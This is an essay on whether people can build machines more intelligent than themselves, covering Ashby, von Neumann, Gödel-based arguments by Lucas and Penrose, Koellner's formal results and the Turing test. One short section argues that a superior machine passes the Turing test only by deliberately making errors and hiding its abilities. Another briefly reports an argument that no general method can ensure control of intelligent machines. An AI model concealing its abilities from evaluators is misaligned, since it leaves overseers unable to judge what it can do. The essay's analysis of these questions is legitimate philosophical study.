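According to Ashford, the linguist Noam Chomsky said that Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov meant as much as a bulldozer's victory in a weight-lifting contest. The remark is reasonable if the question is what the match taught psychologists about human thought, but a bulldozer can lift more than the people who built it.

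### Where the information comes from

The random settings in the Homeostat included combinations that no designer had thought of. At a 1952 Macy conference, one of a series of meetings on cybernetics in New York, the engineer Julian Bigelow objected that randomness adds no information. He was right, because a table of random settings contains no information about which ones will work.

Ashby's answer depends on two separate sources. Randomness supplies the candidates, and the machine's surroundings supply the information about which ones to keep. He developed this idea in a paper of the same year on whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. The editor's introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, which covers several of Ashby's papers, describes the true designer of such a machine as its builder together with the environment that sends it information.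 A win or a loss carries at most one bit of information, but a machine can play millions of games, and its designer need not know in advance what it will learn from them.

The critic is right that a machine's ability has to come from somewhere, but it doesn't all have to come from the designer. Yudkowsky thought that trials usually contribute rather little. If an engineer tests four promising designs and keeps the best, the tests account for at most two bits of selection, and the rest came from the thinking that produced the four designs. But a program that makes a small change to itself a million times, keeping the better of two versions each time, may add as much as a million bits.

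### How long the search would take

Ashby spent about half of his paper on the practical objection that a search through all the possibilities might never finish. Suppose an answer has 1,000 components, such as the settings of an economic policy, and each can take any of 100 values. There are then 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. Testing them all would take more than 10¹⁹⁹² years at one a second, and still about 10¹⁹⁸⁰ years at a trillion a second.

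If someone can test each component separately, however, the number of trials falls to 100 × 1,000, or 100,000. At one a second, that takes a little over a day. Similarly, a burglar has no hope of opening a safe with a thousand dials if the lock responds only when every dial is right, but he can open it in about a day if each dial clicks when it reaches the right number.

The ideal search would be faster still. If every test ruled out half of the remaining combinations, it would take about 6,644 tests, which is also the number of binary digits needed to write down the answer.

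Ashby overestimated the size of a chess search. He imagined ten chessmen on each side with six possible moves each, and calculated 6¹⁰ possibilities at every turn. At a million possibilities a second, a machine would then take nearly a billion billion years to look two moves ahead for both players. But a chess player moves only one man at a time, so there are 60 possibilities at each turn. Four turns give 60⁴, or about 13 million, which the machine would search in about 13 seconds.

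Most real problems fall somewhere between the two kinds of lock. Changing wages affects prices, so nobody can set all the parts of an economic policy independently. Ashby thought that in practice many parts of such a system don't affect one another much of the time, which lets a machine divide the problem into smaller ones. People can also search a model instead of the world. The astronomers Le Verrier and Adams located Neptune in months with pencil and paper, whereas a telescope search might have taken a lifetime.

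Ashby concluded only that the method might work, and his argument supports no more than that. Some problems may be too large for any search, but then people couldn't solve them either. The difficulty therefore gives no special support to the negative claim.

### Von Neumann's threshold

John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped to design the first electronic computers, argued in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966) that a machine above a certain threshold of complexity could build others as complex as itself or more so. Below that threshold, machines could only make things simpler than themselves. It is natural to suppose that this limit applies to all machines, since a car factory, for example, is much more complicated than a car. Von Neumann developed his argument in the late 1940s and early 1950s.

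Von Neumann's machine has three main parts and a tape. One part builds whatever the tape describes, another copies the tape, and a third controls the other two. If the tape describes the whole machine plus an extra device, D, the machine builds a copy of itself with D attached and gives it a copy of the tape.

A sceptic can reply that D was already on the tape, so whoever wrote the tape put it in. But if a copying error alters the description of D, the offspring will have a device that nobody described, and will pass it on. Most such errors do harm, but selection can preserve the few that help. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, reports that von Neumann required his machines to be capable of inheritable mutations, which set them apart from crystals, and that he wanted them to evolve so that they could eventually solve real problems.

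Von Neumann's construction refutes the belief that makers always produce something simpler than themselves. But he admitted that his idea of complexity was vague, and a more complex machine is not necessarily more intelligent, since D might be useless. The construction also does not show whether people are above Kelly's threshold, the amount of mind needed to create a greater mind.

### Evolution as a maker

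Evolution is the best counterexample to the principle that makers can't give what they lack, because it produced human beings without any intelligence guiding it. Natural selection works much like Ashby's amplifier, with mutations supplying random variations and the environment determining which of them survive.

One objection to drawing much encouragement from this is that our own existence tells us very little about how easily evolution produces intelligence, or how soon engineers who imitated it might succeed. Whether intelligent life evolves on one planet in ten or on one in a trillion trillion, everyone who wonders about the matter lives on a planet where it did evolve. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

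The objection works against anyone who infers from evolution that the task must be easy, but it does not save the principle. A woman who survives a fall from an aeroplane has not shown that such falls are safe, but she has refuted the claim that nobody survives them. Similarly, if a maker without intelligence has produced intelligence even once, and even by extraordinary luck, no law forbids it.

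The objection also doesn't apply to some of the evidence from evolution. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and had a very simple nervous system at most. Octopuses have since become clever enough to open jars. People would exist even if octopuses had remained as simple as clams, so the selection effect doesn't explain octopus intelligence. That intelligence is some evidence that evolution can reach the octopus's level without extraordinary luck, though not that it easily reaches ours.

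### Single minds and civilisations

Chollet's version of the negative claim is that a single human brain cannot design an intelligence greater than itself. He based it on history rather than on any law about what makers can create. Billions of people have lived, and none has designed such an intelligence alone. In his view most human ability lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions, and civilisation as a whole, rather than any individual, might create something more intelligent than a person.

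The science fiction writer Ted Chiang takes a similar view in *Why computers won't make themselves smarter*. He imagines a person with an IQ of 300 who can work out how to raise someone else's from 300 to 350, so that the second person can raise a third to 400. He argues that if intelligence worked like this, we should see it happening at lower IQs, where the task should be easier. Many people have an IQ of 130, but none has been able to raise anyone's from 70 to 100. Chiang attributes the accelerating pace of invention to billions of people using better tools, and does not expect computers to produce that acceleration by themselves.

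His example is less persuasive about machines than about people, because engineers can choose every part of a new device but nobody can rearrange a living brain at will. Ashby remarked that the Romans must sometimes have thought of breeding stronger slaves. Even if they had failed completely, they could not have inferred anything about steam engines from that failure.

Chiang also doubts that anyone could prove an endless intelligence explosion impossible, because such questions probably cannot be settled by mathematical proof. He therefore agrees with something like the fourth premise. But he does not conclude that the question is pointless, since people can still ask whether there is good reason to expect an explosion, and he thinks there is not.

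Neither Chollet nor Chiang is committed to the negative claim, because a civilisation consists of people, so if a civilisation can build the machine, people can. Their view does make the comparison harder, since a machine that outdoes each of its thousand engineers may still fall short of the civilisation that trained them. But if the engineers' libraries and colleagues count as part of their intelligence, the machine should be allowed the same libraries and the help of other machines.

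### Who gets the credit

Time's *The Mind in the Machine* describes how computers guided Apollo to the Moon, calculated its position and speed, and triggered the firing of the descent rocket. The essay then says that computers did not get men to the Moon, because "a machine is merely a means". This is sensible if the question is who deserves the praise, since people chose the goal and took the risks. But it does not show whether the astronauts could have done the same calculations in their heads.

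Someone can always credit a machine's achievements to people. If it proves a theorem, he can credit its builders, and if they could not have proved it, he can credit the people who wrote the texts used to train it. Under this rule, the claim that no machine can exceed its makers is true by definition, so it gives no information about what machines can do. By the same rule, Kasparov's trainers would get the credit for his victories and, in an example of Yudkowsky's, the teachers who taught Shakespeare the alphabet would get the credit for his plays.

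A more reasonable suspicion is that somebody supplied the machine with the particular answer it gave, and an examiner can test for this. In 1951 Turing proposed, as a safeguard, that a schoolmaster who did not know how the machine worked should teach it, while the mechanic who built it stayed out of the lessons. He added that the only purpose of this arrangement was to check the mechanic's good faith, and that nobody would bother with it while the machine was still experimental.

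Turing also wanted each machine to have a tape of random 0s and 1s to settle some of its choices. He thought this would help in experiments, because an experimenter could steer a machine's development by fixing, say, ten of the choices. Ten such choices can turn out in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways, so about one machine in 1,024 would make the same ten by chance and develop at least as far. Although Turing did not propose it, the same arithmetic could help to expose a dishonest mechanic. A mechanic who secretly fixed ten choices would have put in ten bits, in Ashby's units. If an examiner trained several thousand machines whose choices had not been fixed, and a few did as well as the suspicious one, then cheating of this kind need not have contributed more than about ten bits.

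The safeguard prevents the mechanic from supplying the answers, but not the schoolmaster. This matters more for today's language models, whose teachers include everyone who wrote their training text. An examiner can address this by choosing problems that nobody had solved when the training ended, and by giving the builders the same texts and plenty of time to try the problems themselves.

For some games, engineers can build a program that learns without a human teacher. In 2017 the company DeepMind gave its program AlphaZero the rules of chess but no records of human games. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and within a day it was beating Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. The engineers who built AlphaZero could not have told it which moves to play, and any of them would have lost a game against it.

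## Whether a mathematical theorem could settle the question

A theorem could rule out a kind of machine before anyone tried to build it. The fourth premise of the unfalsifiability argument is that no accepted theorem does this for machines more intelligent than their builders. Several people have claimed that one does. But theorems describe exactly defined objects, so anyone who applies one to people and machines needs assumptions about how they correspond to those objects. Most of the disagreement is about these assumptions.

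### Gödel's theorem and Lucas's argument

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules so explicit that a machine could check any proof in it. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published his first incompleteness theorem. Barkley Rosser soon strengthened it to show that no consistent formal system that includes simple arithmetic can prove or disprove every statement of arithmetic.

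Gödel used a numerical code for formulas and proofs to construct a statement about whole numbers that amounts to "This statement cannot be proved in the system". Logicians call this statement the system's Gödel sentence. If the system proved it, the system could also verify by a finite calculation that the proof exists. It would then prove the statement's denial as well and be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove its Gödel sentence, so the sentence is true. Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

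The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, argued from this that minds are not machines:

1. A machine has a finite number of parts and types of operation, so a formal system can represent everything it could produce as true.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, it cannot produce the Gödel sentence of that system as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
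4. For any machine, there is therefore something that a person can do and the machine cannot, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

An engineer could add the missing sentence as an axiom, but that would make a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. The same would happen if the engineer added a device that kept generating Gödel sentences. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989).

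Even if the argument succeeded, it would give the negative claim little support. Lucas wrote that the issue was not "whether machines or minds are superior, but whether they are the same". He expected machines to outdo people in some respects, and called the question they could not answer "niggling, even trivial". One such question would prevent a machine from matching or outdoing people on every possible task, but it would hardly matter in a comparison based on two hundred tasks.

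Lucas also allowed that people might create an artificial mind. A complicated enough construction of "valves and relays" might answer Gödel's question correctly, in which case he would say its builders had made a mind, not a machine. If it was also more intelligent than its builders, the claim that people cannot build machines more intelligent than themselves would survive only because of how Lucas used the word "machine".

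### Knowing that the machine is consistent

The argument's weak point is the step where a person sees that the Gödel sentence is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that the sentence is true *if* the system is consistent, and a machine can prove this conditional too. The person has an advantage over the machine only if she knows that the system is consistent. Lucas admitted that "there is no absolute proof of this".

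The Harvard philosopher Peter Koellner shows how much she would have to know in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018). He takes Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and adds the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers. The hypothesis is equivalent to a statement that no whole number has a certain property that anyone can check for by calculation. If the hypothesis were false, Peano arithmetic could prove that some number has the property, and the combined system would contradict itself. The system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true, and in 2018 nobody knew whether it was.

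People now know that it is true. As Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Levent Alpöge found a computer-checked proof in November 2026 with the help of the AI model Claude. This system is therefore no longer an example of unknown consistency, but since the mathematician needed a machine to learn the answer, the proof is poor evidence of human superiority. Koellner's point does not depend on this problem. To know whether each system is consistent, a person would have to know the answer to every problem of this form. No machine can do that, so anyone who assumes that people can has assumed what Lucas set out to prove.

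The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas replied that people are consistent apart from their mistakes. He argued that an inconsistent system proves every statement, while people reject many statements and withdraw one side of a contradiction when they notice it. But mathematicians were confident in the everyday theory of sets until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1901. And even if Lucas knew that he was consistent, he could conclude that a particular machine was consistent only if he also knew that it was equivalent to him. A machine might be equivalent to him without his knowing it.

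Lucas thought that the mind could outdo each new machine, but Cheng (2019), in *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, points out that repeatedly adding a statement of a system's consistency to the system requires more than consistency. Let S be Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". S is consistent, because Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency and so cannot refute the new axiom. But adding the true statement "S is consistent" to S produces a contradiction, because S can be consistent only if Peano arithmetic is. To keep adding such statements safely, a mathematician must also know that the system does not prove certain falsehoods.

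The argument also assumes that the machine never withdraws an answer. In a 1948 report that Maguire and colleagues quote, Turing observed that Gödel's limit applies only if people will not tolerate an occasional wrong result. He added that freedom from mistakes "is not a requirement for intelligence". A machine could call every system consistent, search for a contradiction, and change its verdict if it found one. It would eventually give the right verdict on every system, although an observer could not always tell whether the current verdict was final.

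Lucas considered a similar machine that the logician Hartley Rogers had proposed. It would adopt unproved statements as provisional axioms and drop any that led to a contradiction. Lucas replied that he could use Gödel's method on this machine too. But the version of the theorem he relied on applies to statements that a machine can list without taking one back. Mathematicians also trust their axioms provisionally, so it's hard to see why a machine that does the same would be less able.

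### Penrose's second argument

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose tried to make his argument without having to know which machine a mathematician might be. He supposes that a mathematician is some machine, F. She accepts only what she can establish beyond doubt, so she concludes that her mathematical beliefs are true, and therefore that everything F proves is true.

Adding to F the assumption that she is F gives a new system, F′. If she is F, everything F′ proves is true, so F′ is consistent and its Gödel sentence is true. But she has just derived this sentence from the assumption that she is F, so F′ can derive it too. This contradicts Gödel's theorem, by which a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own Gödel sentence. She is therefore not F, whichever machine F is.

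Penrose's argument requires the mathematician to apply the ideas of truth and provability to statements that themselves contain those ideas. Doing so without restriction leads to paradoxes such as "This statement is false". The argument therefore needs rules that avoid the paradoxes without blocking her reasoning. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, proved that Penrose's argument is invalid in DTK, a system with such rules.

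*Penrose New Argument and Paradox* goes further and proves that no consistent theory allows a straightforward version of the argument. The paper also describes a theory in which Penrose's general strategy works, but only because of a feature that the author considers pathological. In *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, Antonella Corradini and Sergio Galvan restricted the formulas to arithmetic to defend the two steps that Koellner had rejected, but still found the argument partly inconclusive.

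Penrose thinks that mathematicians can do what no computer can because their brains use physical processes that a computer cannot simulate. Most physicists see no sign of such processes. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues from current physics that anything a physical system can calculate can also be calculated by a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. But even if Penrose is right, it does not follow that people cannot build machines more intelligent than themselves. Engineers who understood these processes might build a device that used them. The device would not be a computer in the ordinary sense, but it could be more intelligent than the engineers.

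### Gödel's own conclusion

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew a weaker conclusion from his theorem than Lucas did. Suppose that every arithmetical statement an idealised human mind could prove is true, and that some machine produces exactly those statements. The machine is then consistent, so by Gödel's theorem there is some truth of arithmetic that it does not produce. The idealised mind could not prove that truth either, nor could it prove its denial, which is false. If such a machine exists, therefore, no human mind could ever determine whether that statement is true.

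So either no machine produces exactly K, or some problems of arithmetic are absolutely unsolvable for the human mind, or both. Logicians call this result Gödel's disjunction, and Gödel called it a "mathematically established fact". He believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no problem is absolutely unsolvable for it, but did not claim to have proved either.

The logician Hao Wang recorded Gödel's remarks in conversation. In a version Wang published in 1974, Gödel allowed that a theorem-proving machine equivalent to mathematical intuition might exist, and that people might even discover it by experience, though they could not prove it was equivalent. In another version, which Koellner quotes, Gödel said that in such a case either people would not know the machine's exact specification or they would not know that it worked correctly. He thought the case highly unlikely for other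 reasons.

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised the same possibility in "God, the Devil, and Gödel" (1967), an influential criticism of Lucas. He argued that Lucas's reasoning does not rule out that Lucas is a machine. At most, it shows that if he is one, he cannot know which one.

Gödel's remark supports the unfalsifiability argument less than it seems to. He described a machine that nobody could prove equal to the mind, but he meant a mathematical proof that the two match over infinitely many statements. People decide that one mathematician is better than another without such a proof. They look at the problems each has solved, and they could do the same with a machine.

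The mind in Gödel's disjunction also differs from any real builder's in having unlimited time and making no mistakes. In Koellner's version it knows every logical truth, including some with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Any arithmetical theorem that follows from axioms people accept is therefore in K, even if no living mathematician could find the proof. A machine could outdo every mathematician who ever lives without producing anything outside K, so the disjunction leaves open whether people can build a machine more intelligent than themselves.

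### What Koellner's results cover

Koellner began with a formal system called EA_T, which combines Peano arithmetic with rules for truth and for what the idealised mind can know. EA_T's truth rules apply only to statements that do not mention truth. The mind knows all logical truths and whatever follows from things it knows. Everything it knows is true, and if it knows something, it knows that it knows it. Koellner granted the mind these unrealistic powers to make things easier for Lucas and Penrose.

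The logician William Reinhardt proved in the 1980s that Gödel's disjunction is a theorem of EA_T. He and Timothy Carlson also settled the status of three claims that are easy to confuse.

| Claim | Status in EA_T |
|---|---|
| The idealised mind matches some machine | Consistent with the system (Reinhardt) |
| The idealised mind knows that it matches some machine | Consistent with the system (Carlson) |
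| There is a particular machine that the idealised mind knows it matches | Refutable (Reinhardt) |

Someone can know that one ticket in a raffle will win without knowing which one. Similarly, the idealised mind may know that it is a machine without knowing which machine it is. Koellner suspects that Lucas and Penrose refuted the last claim in the table but thought they had refuted the first.

These results show that nobody can prove from the principles of EA_T that the mind surpasses every machine, but they leave open whether someone could refute it from those principles. To rule out both proof and refutation, Koellner used DTK, a formal system in which truth can apply to statements that mention truth. He proved that Gödel's disjunction is also a theorem of DTK, and that neither half of it can be proved or refuted in that system.

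Corradini and Galvan (2024) examine the conditions on this result in *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*. The result concerns only statements of arithmetic, and Koellner assumes that DTK is correct about arithmetic. In its full language, which can also express statements about truth and knowledge, DTK does prove the formula expressing that no machine matches the mind. But the formula is "indeterminate", meaning it is not the kind of statement that DTK treats as true or false, so nobody can conclude within DTK that it is true. Corradini and Galvan avoid this difficulty by deriving a narrower result, that a machine that matched the idealised mind in arithmetic would still miss some statement outside arithmetic that the mind could know.

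According to Cheng, Koellner concluded that the two halves of Gödel's disjunction are either indefinite or among the best examples of absolutely undecidable statements that anyone might find. This is close to the conclusion of the unfalsifiability argument, but DTK leaves undecided whether a machine could match everything an idealised mind could prove in arithmetic, not whether a real machine could outdo real people. People might also come to accept further principles that decide Koellner's question, though he gives reasons to doubt that a different theory of truth would help.

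Corradini and Galvan stress that a difference between mind and machine would not make the mind superior. A machine might prove arithmetical statements that people could never know, though Corradini and Galvan argue that people could not then know the machine to be consistent. That claim is too strong, because their proof assumes that a consistent system proves only truths. S, the system with a false axiom, is a counterexample, because people can know that it is consistent even though it proves a falsehood, which they cannot know.

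The argument does work with "always right" in place of "consistent". If people knew that everything the machine proved was true, they could learn each statement by watching the machine prove it, so the machine would not exceed them. People could therefore never prove that a machine whose mathematics went beyond K was always right. They might still have good reason to trust it, as a patient can trust a doctor whose reasoning he cannot follow.

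### Learning to behave like a person

In 2024, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claimed to have proved that it is computationally intractable to create human-like or human-level cognition. A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no computer could keep up. They imagined an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw examples of situations paired with the ways people behaved in them. From these she must find a program, A, that is no longer than a given limit and does better than chance:

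Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s is the set of those that count as human-like in s. If 5 of 100 behaviours are human-like, a random choice succeeds 5% of the time, and the program has to do slightly better. The margin ε(n) may shrink as the size of the situations, n, grows, but no faster than some fixed power of n. The chance that Dr Ingenia's method finds such a program only has to be non-negligible in the same sense.

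The proof relies on an older problem, in which someone receives examples that each pair an input with a 0 or a 1. Either some short, fast program always predicts the number from the input, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to find out which. If Dr Ingenia had a method that worked for every kind of data, she could solve this problem by running the method on the examples and testing the program it produced. Computer scientists have strong reasons to think that no fast method can solve the problem, so they also doubt that she could have such a method.

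But Dr Ingenia only needs a method that works for human behaviour, not for every kind of data, as Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure. When people play chess, for example, their moves follow the rules of the game. The proof shows that any given method would fail on some data, but not that it would fail on human behaviour.

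Guerzhoy also shows that the same reasoning would lead to false conclusions about other tasks. If the examples were labeled pictures from ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use to train image-recognition programs, every step of the proof would be the same, yet programs have learned to classify those pictures. The proof would also apply to the trivial task of sorting pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

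To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that it is hard to learn. Guerzhoy considers one approach, which starts from the idea that people can carry out any algorithm, including some whose results nobody could learn to predict from examples. But people have limited memory and often work with pen and paper, and their written steps might make the task much easier to learn. A repair would also have to account for learning programs whose design suits their data, such as some image-recognition programs. Guerzhoy claims that nobody has proved that learning human behaviour is intractable, but does not claim to have proved that it is tractable.

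Van Rooij and colleagues concluded that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys" of human minds. A repaired proof might support this conclusion for systems that learn from human behaviour, but the claim that people can build machines more intelligent than themselves does not require a machine to behave like a person. AlphaZero surpassed its builders at chess without seeing any human games. A machine might similarly be more intelligent than people across many tasks while imitating them very poorly.

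### Rice's theorem and single machines

In 1936 Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to any property that depends only on what a program computes, not on how it is written, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. By Rice's theorem, no program can determine, for every program, whether that program has such a property.

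Suppose someone had an infallible test for whether a program can play chess. Given any program P, she could write a new program that runs P and then, if P stops, plays chess. The new program can play chess only if P stops, so she could use her test to find out whether P stops. Turing proved that no method can do this for every program. The same reasoning, with "is intelligent" in place of "can play chess", seems to show that nobody could have an infallible test for intelligence.

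Fox reports that Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that no general method can ensure that people control intelligent machines, because such a method would solve Turing's halting problem. Fox disputes part of this reasoning. He finds that Rice's theorem cannot in general show whether traits such as being intelligent, contained or moral are undecidable, so it may be possible to decide whether an arbitrary machine has them.

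The theorem needs to be applied with care here because it ignores how long a program takes, and people who test intelligence usually care about time. If P ran for a billion years before the chess began, nobody would call the combined program a good player. Whether a program completes fifty tasks within an hour is decidable, because an examiner can run it for an hour and check the results.

Even where the theorem applies, it rules out only a single method that works for every program. Each program may still have a method that works for it. A program that only prints the number 7 obviously stops, and engineers often write much longer programs in ways that let them prove how those programs will behave. Fox agrees that such proofs may be possible for particular AI systems and traits, such as whether people can switch a system off.

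Maguire and colleagues make a related point about an observer who can question a program but cannot see it. However many questions she asks, more than one program could have given the same answers. A device that has answered a million multiplication problems correctly might get the next one wrong. They conclude that the question of whether a machine can match human intelligence has no practical use. But the same reasoning applies to a pocket calculator and to a human mathematician, and it shows only that a finite test cannot prove how something will behave in infinitely many cases. This limit does not prevent an examiner from comparing a machine with its builders on an agreed list of two hundred tasks, because there are only two hundred results to check.

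## What the Turing test would show

The fifth premise of the unfalsifiability argument is that a test such as the Turing test only moves the dispute to the test itself. For decades people argued about this without any results, because no machine had passed a careful version. Language models began to pass such versions in 2025, so people can now examine what a pass settles.

### The imitation game

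Turing described the test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* as a game for a man, a woman and an interrogator. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and types questions to find out which of them is the man. The man tries to mislead him. Asked about the length of his hair, the man might reply that it is shingled and that the longest strands are about nine inches long. The woman tries to help, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. Insisting that she is the woman does not help, since the man can type the same words.

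A machine then takes the man's part. Turing asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as when a man and a woman play. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part. In the version researchers usually treat as standard, a machine and a person of either sex both try to convince the interrogator that they are human.

Turing proposed the game as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?", which he considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He argued that if the meaning of "think" depended on how people commonly use the word, an opinion poll would settle the question, which he found absurd. The game also separates mental abilities from physical ones. The players type, so the machine needs no skin or voice, but the interrogator can still ask about almost any subject. Turing's examples include a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem.

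Turing predicted that by about the year 2000 computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. These figures are part of his prediction and not of the test, as *Who are you?* (2026) points out, though people sometimes treat them as the pass mark.

Turing also accepted that a machine might think and still fail the test. A man who pretended to be a machine would fail at once, because he is slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. In the same way, a machine might do something that ought to count as thinking but is very different from what a man does, and so fail to pass for one. Turing raised this objection himself and called it "a very strong one", but he answered that nobody need worry about it if some machine does play the game well.

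### Definition, sufficient condition or evidence

The philosopher Ned Block (1981) noted in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that discussions of the test use "intelligent" to mean something like having thought or reason at all, not in the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. This limits what passing the test could show about whether machines can be more intelligent than their builders, but the limit depends on how people interpret the test.

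Some read the test as a definition of intelligence, so that being intelligent means passing it. It would then make no sense to ask whether a machine that passed was really intelligent, or whether one that failed was intelligent but had a faulty keyboard. Block objected that this treats a measuring instrument as infallible. Turing did not intend the test as a definition. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes a 1952 BBC discussion in which he said that he did not want to define thinking, and that if he had to, he could say only that it was "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head". As a definition, the test would also be useless for comparing a machine with its builders, because if both passed, it would show only that both were intelligent.

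On a second reading, passing the test is sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, so a machine that fails may still be intelligent. This reading fits Turing's concession much better. A pass would then refute people who hold the negative claim because they think machines can't be intelligent. It would not refute those who think machines can be intelligent but never more intelligent than their builders, and it would not establish the positive claim.

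According to Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, James Moor's *An analysis of the turing test* (1976) held that passing the test could supply good inductive evidence of intelligence, though later discoveries might overturn it. Douglas Stalker replied that a pass was better explained by the machine following a computational procedure. Moor answered that intelligence was at least as good an explanation. But the two explanations compete only if nothing that follows a procedure can be intelligent. Otherwise both could be true, just as a fever can be explained both by the chemistry of the patient's blood and by an infection.

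If a pass is evidence, it can change the probability of the positive claim without proving it. The size of the change should depend on why a person doubted the claim. Someone who thought no machine would ever cope with ordinary conversation should change his mind a good deal, but someone who always expected fluent machines, and nothing beyond that, has learned very little.

### Why a superior machine has to hide

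Turing considered the objection that an interrogator could identify the machine by its "deadly accuracy" in arithmetic. He replied that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The witness waits about 30 seconds and answers 105,621. The right answer is 105,721, but Turing does not comment on the error.

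The machine also has to answer at a human pace. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, imagines a program that imitates somebody's aunt. It would have to pause longer before dividing 40,803 by 203 than before adding 347 and 702, or the judge would soon recognize it as a machine.

The more a machine exceeds people at something the interrogator asks about, the more ability it has to conceal to pass the Turing test. A pass therefore shows at most that the machine can match people in conversation. The interrogator cannot tell from a pass whether the machine could have done better.

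A machine may or may not be more intelligent than its builders, and it may pass or fail, which makes four cases.

| | It passes | It fails |
|---|---|---|
| **More intelligent than its builders** | It hides its extra abilities well | It answers too well or too fast, or has never learned human habits |
| **Not more intelligent than its builders** | It converses as well as people do, or the judges are easy to fool | It converses badly, or in a style that people find odd |

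Machines that are more intelligent than people and machines that are only as intelligent can both pass or fail the Turing test, so neither result shows which kind a machine is. A pass would be evidence of superiority only if superior machines passed more often than equal ones. Superior machines may be better at pretending to be human, but they also have more ability to hide. If both kinds would pass 80% of the time, a pass would not change the odds that a machine is superior.

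The conversation can still contain evidence that the verdict leaves out. Suppose the interrogator asks for a proof of a theorem that nobody has been able to prove, and receives a correct one ten seconds later. He will identify the machine at once, so it fails the test, but he has also seen it do something that its builders could not. However, he learned this by checking the proof, which he could have done without playing the game.

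### The seagull test

French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, compared the test to an imaginary test of flight. On a Nordic island where seagulls are the only known flying animals, two philosophers try to define flying but keep finding counterexamples. A thrown pebble moves through the air, a child's balloon stays up for a long time, and penguins have wings and feathers. The philosophers give up on a definition and agree to certify as flying anything they cannot tell from a seagull. They may run any experiment they like, but they can watch only two radar screens, one tracking a real seagull and the other the machine being tested.

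Soap bubbles and bullets rightly fail this test, but so do helicopters, jet aeroplanes, bats, beetles and hummingbirds. The philosophers have agreed that failing proves nothing, so they do not conclude that aeroplanes cannot fly, but they can never use the test to confirm that one can. French concluded that their test was for flight as a Nordic seagull practises it, and that the Turing test is likewise for intelligence as human beings practise it.

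An engineer might build an aeroplane that could pass the seagull test, but it would have to dip and glide at a seagull's speed while the philosophers watched. Their screens would not show that it could also cross an ocean in a few hours. French himself complained that the Turing test "admits of no degrees". We think dogs are more intelligent than sparrows, and monkeys more than dogs, but all three fail it.

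French also argued that a clever interrogator could always expose a machine that had not lived a human life. People recognise "butter" as a word more quickly if they have just seen "bread", because they associate the two. An interrogator could measure such effects in a group of people the day before the test, then see which witness's timings were closer to the group's. She could also ask the witnesses to rate invented words, such as "Flugly", which might be a good name for a child's teddy bear, or "Flugblogs", which would be a terrible name for a breakfast cereal. French thought that the only practical way for a machine to acquire all these associations was to experience the world as people do.

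He accepted that a machine able to pass would be intelligent, but he objected that the test would fail every intelligent machine that was not very similar to us.

### Block's table of conversations

Block argued against the test by describing a machine that could pass it without being intelligent. Two people can type only a limited number of sentences in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Block imagined a large team of programmers who go through all of these conversations and keep those in which one party always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would.

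The machine stores these conversations. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its next line. When he replies, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on for an hour. It would give a sensible answer to whatever he typed. Yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had thought of every reply in advance.

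Block compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Spectators may think him a genius until they learn his method. But Block wrote that if engineers built a machine with general ways of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own rather than its programmers'.

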